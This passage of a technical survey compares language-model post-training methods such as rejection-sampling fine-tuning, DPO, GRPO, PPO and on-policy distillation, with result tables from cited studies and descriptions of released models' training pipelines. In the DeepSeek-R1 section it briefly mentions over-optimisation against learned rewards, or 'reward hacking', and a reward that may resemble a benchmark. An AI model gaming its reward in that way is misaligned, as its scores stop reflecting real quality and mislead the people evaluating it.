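| DPO (one pair, β = 0.1) | 0.05 on one of the two | −0.05 on one of the six |
| GRPO | 1.73 on each of the two | −0.58 on each of the six |

The ratios within a row matter more than differences in scale between rows, because the learning rate can make up for the latter. If the developer picks the pair at random, DPO uses each right answer half the time and each wrong one a sixth of the time. Its average weights are then in the ratio 3 to −1, the same as GRPO's. The two methods' ratios match for any mix of right and wrong answers while the model still equals its reference. DPO's first step on a prompt therefore points, on average, in the same direction as GRPO's, unless the loss divides by answer length.

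The methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt. DPO at first gives the same weight to every prompt that yields a pair. GRPO gives the most weight to prompts that the model solves about half the time, because its positive weights add up to 4 when four of eight answers are right and to 2.65 when only one is. RFT favours easy prompts and trains even on those where all eight answers are right, which DPO and GRPO skip.

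Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO with a verifier is a kind of supervised fine-tuning. Without the KL penalty and clipping, its objective is a sum of two terms, one that raises the probability of right answers and one that lowers the probability of wrong ones. They call training on this objective filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning and report that it performed comparably to GRPO on benchmarks including GSM8K and Countdown, a number puzzle. But their version gives wrong answers a negative weight, which RFT doesn't do, so the result doesn't show that RFT is equivalent to GRPO.

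They also attribute the growing length of answers during training to GRPO's loss. The loss gives every token in an answer the same advantage, divided by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a fifth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 200. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. The effect on length therefore depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

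### Mathematics with a verifier

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these methods on the same problems. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000 maths problems. For RAFT and GRPO, the current model generated four answers to each prompt. RAFT here is RFT repeated in rounds, and RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

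| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored only 0.2 points below GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 below on the smaller one. On the larger model, plain RAFT scored about the same as PPO and 3.8 points below RAFT++, a wider gap than the one between many of the algorithms. Adding the ratio without clipping made RAFT perform worse than adding neither.

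RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a much faster fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The fall left RAFT++ with fewer different solutions to learn from. They then raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability from each batch. On the LLaMA model, this kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training. Raising the limit may therefore be a fairly simple way to recover part of what RAFT++ loses by ignoring wrong answers.

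Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, which they ran with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. With those rewards, training on a prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong lowers the probability of every answer, with no correct one to reinforce. Removing such prompts gave the largest gain in reward. Removing the all-correct prompts did little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO does better mainly because it drops all-wrong prompts, whose advantages are all zero.

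One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, yet it raised the KL divergence without improving reward. The ablation used only the LLaMA model and measured reward on the training problems, so its conclusion is less certain than the comparison in the table.

The better evidence on DPO comes from *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and varied how often the sampler received the latest weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

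| Training | Sampler refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing every 100 updates closed the whole gap between offline and online DPO. The differences among the last four rows are small compared with the standard errors, which are over 1 point on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. Those errors come from sampling each model's answers 50 times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

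To use more of each batch, the researchers also averaged the DPO loss over every possible right–wrong pair (12 pairs in the eight-answer example), but this made no substantial difference. Adding the GRPO loss on top didn't either, nor did adding a likelihood term for the right answer, which had helped Pang and colleagues on GSM8K. The right answers didn't lose much probability in these runs, so there was little likelihood displacement for the term to correct.

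These results don't show whether RFT or iterative DPO is better. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test RFT. Xiong and colleagues put RAFT 3.5 points ahead of iterative DPO, but ran DPO with a separate codebase, so some of that gap may come from the software. Pang and colleagues found that, after one round on GSM8K, fine-tuning on the correct solutions beat plain DPO but fell well behind DPO with the added likelihood term.

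### Where reinforcement learning pulls ahead

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap between RFT and GRPO. In its synthetic task, the model had to filter and transform a range of integers, then report one number, such as a count or a median. Both methods trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. RFT drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO drew eight answers to each of eight prompts at every one of 300 steps. With 100 prompts, each method therefore sampled 19,200 answers.

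| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

These are percentages of 300 test problems, averaged over three training runs. The untrained model scored 67.3%, so RFT hardly improved it. Poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry tried 27 RFT configurations and only one GRPO recipe. Answers that hit the length limit counted as wrong, and GRPO had more of them. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if all of RFT's cut-off answers were counted as right.

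Chaudhry used the 73-prompt set to test whether GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring prompts with uniform results. The set contained only prompts for which the untrained model had produced both right and wrong answers in eight tries. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that this selection would let RFT close most of its gap with GRPO, but it didn't help RFT at all. However, 20 of the 27 prompts removed were hard, and RFT had found at least one right answer to most of those among its 192 samples, so the selection also removed some of RFT's most useful data.

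In a further test, RFT ran for three rounds on the 73 prompts, sampling each time from the newest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. When Chaudhry re-evaluated the same model on a different machine, its score could change by 2.3 points. The gain from the extra rounds is not much larger than that, whereas the 8-to-11-point gaps are much larger.

Chaudhry limits the conclusion to this RFT recipe, tested on one synthetic task with one model and at most 100 prompts. Most of the RFT runs sampled only once, from the untrained model, whereas the RFT methods that have matched GRPO keep sampling from the model as it trains.

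Repeated sampling does not always close the gap. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without written reasoning. They repeatedly sampled from the latest model for RFT but used a fixed set of pairs for DPO. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
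|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Offline DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| RFT | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

PPO scored within 2 points of GRPO on all three models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, GRPO's lead over RFT was only 1 to 4 points. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4 or 5%, no method made much difference.

RFT can also make a model worse. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems. With RAFT, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 41.5% to 14.1%, while GRPO raised it to 50.9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 61.1% to 67.0% with RAFT and to 71.0% with GRPO. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods were almost level, at 41.8% with RAFT and 43.0% with GRPO.

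### Why the gap varies

The studies differ in how often they refresh the sampler. Xiong and colleagues refreshed it at every iteration, and their RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. Chaudhry's three-round version of RFT averaged about 650 training steps per round, whereas in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, refreshing every 100 steps was frequent enough for DPO. The 30% of the gap that Chaudhry's version recovered may therefore understate how much fresh samples can help RFT. But the factual-recall result suggests that fresh samples are sometimes not enough.

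The number of prompts also matters. With 100 prompts, RFT trains the model repeatedly on the same problems and correct answers, which it can memorise. With hundreds of thousands of problems, the model keeps training on new ones. GRPO also reused its prompts in Chaudhry's experiment, but the model generated new answers each time, and these changed as the model changed.

RFT also underuses the hardest prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for RFT. GRPO gained most on hard test problems, where training on the mixed set raised its accuracy from 29% to 58%, while the RFT models stayed between 23% and 30%. Chaudhry kept every correct answer for RFT and suggests that capping the number per prompt might narrow the gap.

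The factual-recall study by Yang and colleagues supports this. They sorted training questions by how often the right answer appeared among 128 samples from the model before training. It never appeared for about 18% of the questions, yet training with GRPO on these alone produced about 83% of the full gain. Some of the right answers did appear during training. GRPO gives a right answer a weight of 2.65 when it is the only one among eight samples, but 0.38 when seven of the eight are right, so these rare successes have a large effect on training.

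Tuning and implementation also explain some of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues tuned all their methods, and RAFT still gained 3.8 points from the importance-sampling ratio and clipping, which many versions of RFT lack. But when Carrino and colleagues removed both from GRPO, the simplified method did at least as well on GSM8K with all three models. The ratio corrects for answers that an older policy wrote, so a method that samples afresh for each update doesn't need it.

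No experiment here varies all of these factors separately. In particular, none runs RFT with fresh samples at every update, many prompts and a cap on easy ones, and then adds wrong answers as the only change.

### What wrong answers contribute

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of wrong answers. They trained one copy of a model only to make its right answers more probable, and another only to make its wrong answers less probable. Throughout training, both copies sampled answers from their current policies, using 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

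In theory, training on right answers and training on wrong ones should teach a model the same thing. If p is the chance of a right answer, the first objective is to raise p and the second is to lower 1 − p, so they have the same gradient. The results can differ only because training uses a limited number of samples and takes several steps on each batch.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the effect of a single sample. In the running example, A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that each has its own adjustable score, that C and D are right, and that the model draws one answer. Their formulas give these changes in the scores, up to the learning rate:

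| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) | D (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the right answer C | −0.08 | −0.06 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Penalise the wrong answer A | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

Rewarding C lowers the probability of D, although D is also right. Penalising A raises the probability of every other answer in proportion to its current value. This raises D, but it raises B, which is wrong, more than either right answer because B is already more probable. Penalties alone therefore work well only if the model already gives right answers a fair share of the remaining probability.

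Training on right answers also continues after the model has solved a problem, whereas training on wrong answers stops when there are no more of them. The continued updates cancel out on average, but those from any one batch favour whichever right answers happened to appear in it, and over time this reduces variety.

Zhu and colleagues measured variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

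| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the model trained only on wrong answers almost matched PPO and GRPO with one attempt per problem, and did no worse than the untrained model with 256. The model trained only on right answers improved with one attempt but did worse than the untrained model with 256. Weighted REINFORCE, which Zhu and colleagues propose, uses both kinds of answer but gives right ones a tenth as much weight as wrong ones. The AIME results are much less certain because that competition has only 30 problems, so 56.7% means 17 solved and 46.7%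 means 14.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length, switched off. Training on wrong answers brought it to 94.0% on MATH and GRPO to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement, and they conclude that this method reinforces the model's dominant behaviour at the expense of better ones it already has.

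Zhu and colleagues' success with wrong answers seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong do harm. The strength of the model may explain the difference. A model that is right 63% of the time on every prompt almost never gets all eight answers in a group wrong, while one that is right 13% of the time gets all four wrong in more than half of its groups of four. The harm appeared in a LLaMA model whose average benchmark accuracy started at 13%. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong existing abilities, such as Qwen.

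The importance of negative feedback also depends on the model, although Carrino and colleagues conclude that it is essential. When they set GRPO's negative advantages to zero, the smallest model dropped to 35.6% on GSM8K, below its starting point. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% without negative advantages and 71.0% with them.

Some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that a model learned much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The 2026 paper proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. For DPO there may be a trade-off, since pairs of very similar answers are also the most likely to cause displacement.

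A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain many sound steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 19,000 solutions from an R1 dataset, all with wrong final answers. The model scored almost 32 points higher than the standard instruction-tuned version on AIME 2024, and only 5 to 10% lower than a model trained on correct solutions to the same prompts. It was imitating longer reasoning than its own, so most of the gain probably came from the style of reasoning. Still, a method that penalises every token of a wrong answer will often penalise good steps along with the mistake.

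### Does training add new abilities?

Pass@k has become the main evidence in a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models at large k. According to Zhu and colleagues, the trained models often lost their advantage and sometimes fell behind. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly shifts probability towards answers the base model could already produce.

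A hypothetical example with two problems shows how accuracy with one attempt can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose training raises the chance of solving the first problem from 60% to 95% but lowers the chance of solving the second from 2% to 0.05%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 31% to 48%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model almost always solves the first but solves the second only 12% of the time. Pass@256 therefore falls from over 99% to 56%.

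Chaudhry's results fit this account. GRPO raised the accuracy of a single sampled answer from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, but with 64 attempts (pass@64) the GRPO models solved 96 to 97% of problems, compared with 98% for the untrained model. None of the RFT models improved pass@64 either. However, the untrained model's score left almost no room for improvement, so this test could have detected a loss of coverage but hardly a gain.

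Results for factual recall are similar. Yang and colleagues found that one or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, and that the gap closed as attempts increased to 256. Training also fixed 6 to 13% of the questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. That doesn't prove that the model learned new facts, because an answer with a probability of 2% has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 128 samples, and rarer answers are missed more often.

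Zhu and colleagues' experiment partly answers Yue and colleagues by showing that training on rewards doesn't inevitably cause the loss at large k. The loss depends on how much weight right answers get. On this evidence, RFT is the method most prone to this loss, and repeated best-of-N selection narrows the range of answers further with each round. But on MATH, training on wrong answers preserved the untrained model's coverage without extending it.

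Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Some of the untrained model's success at large k may therefore be luck. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also of little use without a way to recognise the right answer. Coverage matters most to developers who plan to sample many answers and check them, or to train the model further.

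### When a reward model supplies the scores

PPO and DPO were first compared using learned rewards. In 2024, DPO often did best on academic benchmarks, but companies used PPO for their leading products. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO led on benchmarks because PPO had been badly configured.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" shows that DPO has solutions that PPO doesn't. In its example, the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset has one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the trained model gives the third answer a probability of 0.9. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because it applies to everything the model writes, not only to the answers in the dataset.

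PPO then beat iterative DPO in most of their tests, though the margin varied widely. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%, and called the rest ties. On a safety dataset, both methods gave safe answers over 99% of the time, but PPO's were more helpful. The gap was widest on competitive programming, where test cases supplied the reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved. It had five attempts at each APPS problem, and for each CodeContests problem it could submit 10 of the 1,000 programs it generated.

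| | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO needed careful configuration to perform well. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, fewer than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. Anyone who tested only the first configuration would have concluded that iterative DPO was far better.

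Lanchantin and colleagues revisited the question in 2025 with online DPO and GRPO. They used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The next table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model judges the answers. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 judge) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
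|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was again far behind. Online DPO beat GRPO in three of the four columns, but on Arena-Hard the two judges disagreed about which was better. Refreshing every 100 updates, which had worked for mathematics, was unstable here with the researchers' settings. The training set was small enough that 32 updates covered all of it.

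DPO with fresh samples performed about as well as GRPO on both mathematics and conversation, which weakens the claim that PPO-style methods are better in general. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test code generation or PPO, so their findings don't overturn the programming results.

The choice of reward made a larger difference than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO on conversations alone lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on conversations and maths problems together raised it to 57.3%, almost as high as training on maths alone. It also gave slightly better conversation scores than training on conversations alone. Answers grew longer when the reward model scored them, because it gave longer answers higher scores. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing among saved versions of the model.

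### What each method costs

In the eight-answer example, RFT, DPO and GRPO each generate and score eight answers, so their costs differ only in what they do afterwards.

| | Answers used, of the eight | Networks needed for the update | Sampler refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 2 | policy | once per round |
| DPO | 2 | policy, reference | once per round, or more often |
| GRPO | 8 | policy, and the reference if there is a KL penalty | usually every update |
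| PPO | 8 | policy, critic, and the reference if there is a KL penalty | every few updates |

A reward model, if used, adds to the memory needed for scoring under any of these methods. PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt because its critic supplies the baseline.

DPO needs less memory than GRPO in each training step because it handles two answers per prompt instead of a whole group. Making the group larger may not help, as Lanchantin and colleagues found no further benefit from more than eight answers per prompt with GRPO.

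RFT's updates are simple but can still take a lot of compute. On the easy prompts in Chaudhry's experiment, RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens, nearly four times as many as GRPO, because most of the model's answers were correct and RFT made several passes over them. On the mixed prompts, RFT trained on 15.9 million tokens, compared with 23.0 million for GRPO.

Updating the sampler's weights frequently makes it harder to keep the hardware busy. In a simple online setup, the machines that generate answers wait for new weights after each update, while the machines that train wait for new answers. If the sampler changes only every 100 updates, it can generate all the answers for those updates in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, which take longest to generate answers, and for agents that spend a long time on each task.

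## How released models combine the methods

Developers of released models tend to use fine-tuning on chosen answers, DPO and policy-gradient reinforcement learning one after another, although researchers usually compare them as alternatives. The best evidence comes from technical reports on models with public weights. Developers of closed models publish little about their training algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how similar their pipelines are.

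### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's chat version of Llama 2 began with supervised fine-tuning, for which annotators wrote 27,540 examples. Annotators then compared about 1.4 million pairs of answers, in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the model, each trained with newer reward models and more prompts. Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with new samples from the latest model each time. After that, it further trained the model produced by rejection sampling with 200 to 400 iterations of PPO.

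The reward came from two models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. The PPO stage used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta describes rejection sampling as the broader search, since it tries many answers per prompt, and PPO as the deeper one, since each answer comes from a policy that has just been updated. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds narrows this difference. The reward models, prompts and algorithm all changed between versions, so we can't tell how much of the overall improvement came from PPO.

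Rejection sampling also transferred ability from the 70-billion-parameter model to the smaller ones. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models were trained on its best answers.

Each version started again from the base model and, up to the third, learned only from its predecessor's samples. This made the third version worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all previous versions to the training data and reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures.

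For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) sets out a cycle that Meta ran six times:

1. Collect new human comparisons and train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Sample 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best available model, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
3. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on these answers, together with synthetic data and a little human-curated data.
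4. Apply DPO, mainly with the latest comparisons.

Meta used a reward model to select the fine-tuning data, while people labeled most of the pairs for DPO. Annotators compared answers from two different models, and Meta discarded pairs whose answers were similar in quality. It used recent comparisons for DPO because they came from models close to the one being trained.

Meta's researchers also tried PPO, but found in internal trials that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially at following instructions. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found PPO far better at competitive programming. To fix problems with DPO, Meta changed its loss in two ways. It added a likelihood term for the preferred answer, as Pang and colleagues did, with a weight of 0.2. It also left out formatting tokens. Because these appear in both the preferred and rejected answers, DPO raises and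 lowers their probability at the same time, which could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

Choosing which samples to train on mattered more than generating them. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code without an outside check didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. Meta therefore ran the code and kept only dialogues that passed syntax checks and tests, which produced a dataset of about a million dialogues. Another filter kept code only if earlier Llama models gave it full marks for correctness and style. At first this filter lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many hard prompts, so Meta revised the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. For mathematics, Meta also used reward models that score each step to remove solutions with faulty reasoning.

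### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It ran GRPO on a pre-trained model, sampling 16 answers per question and using rule-based rewards for correct results and the right format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, much as iterative DPO resets its reference.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

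1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning.
2. GRPO, again with 16 answers per question, and with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Rejection sampling, followed by fine-tuning on the selected reasoning together with writing and other general data.
4. GRPO with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

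The table shows scores after each stage. Aider tests code editing, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | Aider | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1534 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1687 | 25.6 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1746 | 44.8 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
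| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 2029 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The small cold-start set made the model better at following instructions but much worse at competition mathematics, and the first round of reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The third stage, which used rejection sampling, brought the largest gain on Aider. DeepSeek attributes this gain to the code-engineering and general data in the mix, so filtered reasoning may have contributed little. No model in the table omits only the rejection-sampling stage, so the results don't directly show whether R1 needed it.

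The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, although DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. It limited their use because longer training on them could lead to over-optimisation, or "reward hacking". Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from a reward that resembled the test, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

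The full pipeline didn't improve everything. R1-Zero scored 88.1 on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, and the finished R1 only 78.8.

Rejection sampling has an advantage when scoring is slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and it proposed rejection sampling as one remedy for later versions. A model trained by reinforcement learning can also generate training data for other models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned reasoning from a model in the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

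### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI uses a simpler sequence in its open models. Its Tülu 3 recipe, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes and reuses, is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The preference labels are synthetic. For OLMo 2, the developers included answers sampled from development versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so that some of the preference pairs were on-policy.

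Olmo 3 keeps this order and uses much less data for the preference stage than for fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's data for both stages, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports two experiments that test whether the DPO stage is worth having. In the first, the developers trained the fine-tuned model further on only the preferred answers from the DPO dataset. Its scores fell on every evaluation, whereas DPO on the same data improved the model. Imitating the preferred answers helps only if they are better than what the model already writes, but DPO needs them only to be better than the rejected ones, which the developers call "delta learning". The result doesn't count against rejection sampling, because that method keeps answers that score above the model's own average.

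In the second experiment, the developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two 7-billion-parameter models, one with the DPO stage and one without. The model with DPO scored higher overall. On AIME 2025 the model without it nearly caught up, so reinforcement learning with a verifier can apparently replace much of what DPO adds in mathematics. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the developers selected the training prompts separately for each starting model and the DPO model had seen more data. It is still better evidence of what a stage contributes than a pipeline's final score, which doesn't show how the model would have performed without that stage.

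### Specialists and distillation in 2026

Several developers now train separate specialists by reinforcement learning and then combine them in one model. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO to train a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following. In the final stage, a single model learned from more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous version. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek made this change because mixing rewards from many domains, or averaging the specialists' weights, often degrades performance.

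In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answers and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each token. The student π then minimises KL(π‖π_E), where π_E is the teacher, with a weighted sum of such terms if there are several teachers. For any reference model,

−KL(π‖π_E) = E[log(π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − KL(π‖π_ref)

so distillation is the usual KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and log(π_E/π_ref) as the reward. Suppose that the teacher is the optimal policy for β = 1 in the four-answer example and the student starts as the reference model. The log-ratios for A, B, C and D are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45, which are the original rewards minus the ideal baseline of 1.55. The teacher thus passes on the reward it was trained with. For longer answers, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the student gets a separate signal for each token instead of one score at the end.

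Distillation has replaced rejection sampling as a way to transfer ability between models. For Llama 3, selected answers from a specialist code model became training data for the main model. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi considered building a fixed dataset from its specialists for the 309-billion-parameter model but chose on-policy distillation, which has the advantage of training the student on its own answers. Upstage, a Korean developer, also used on-policy distillation to combine twelve specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the distillation KL as the only training objective for that stage.

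GLM-5's developers first fine-tune the model, then apply reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks (in which the model acts through tools) and general behaviour. They finish with distillation across the earlier stages, which, according to *GLM-5* (2026), limits the loss of abilities during training. Meta had dealt with the same problem in Llama 2 by keeping samples from earlier rounds.

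Training a student model only to imitate its teachers does little to make it surpass them. For this reason, MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model, adds an outcome reward to the distillation signal, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes. Meta instead puts reinforcement learning last, after supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, and bases it on reward models, verifiers and task success (*Muse Glimmer 30B*, 2026).

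The teachers also have to resemble the student. In *MOPD* (2026), a study of the method behind MiMo-V2-Flash, training was smooth when the teacher came from the same original model as the student. With a larger external teacher it became unstable, and one run collapsed at around step 18. The same experiments are relevant to DeepSeek's decision to compare the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek does this because estimates from only the sampled token are noisy and often make training unstable. With teachers of the same origin, *MOPD* found almost no difference between the sampled-token estimate and one based on the most likely tokens. The run that collapsed with the external teacher used the most likely tokens. The study didn't compare either estimate with the full vocabulary, so DeepSeek may still be right about its own, much larger model.

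The specialists still learn from rewards. For tasks without a verifier, the DeepSeek-V4 model being trained grades answers against written rubrics, replacing the separate reward model that output a number. DeepSeek also trains this grading by reinforcement learning and reports that it takes only a small, varied set of human annotations. As with self-rewarding models, though, the model may miss the same errors when grading that it makes when writing answers.

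The reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Solar Open 2 and Muse Glimmer don't list DPO among the main training stages. These models use reinforcement learning for the human preferences that Llama 3 handled with DPO. Some smaller pipelines still use DPO. Limite 1B, a model with a billion parameters, first trains on a teacher's answers, then goes through a short DPO stage, and then alternates between reinforcement learning and brief fine-tuning. *Limite 1B* (2026) explains that the base model had never trained on its own answers, and that the developers considered such training essential for good performance.

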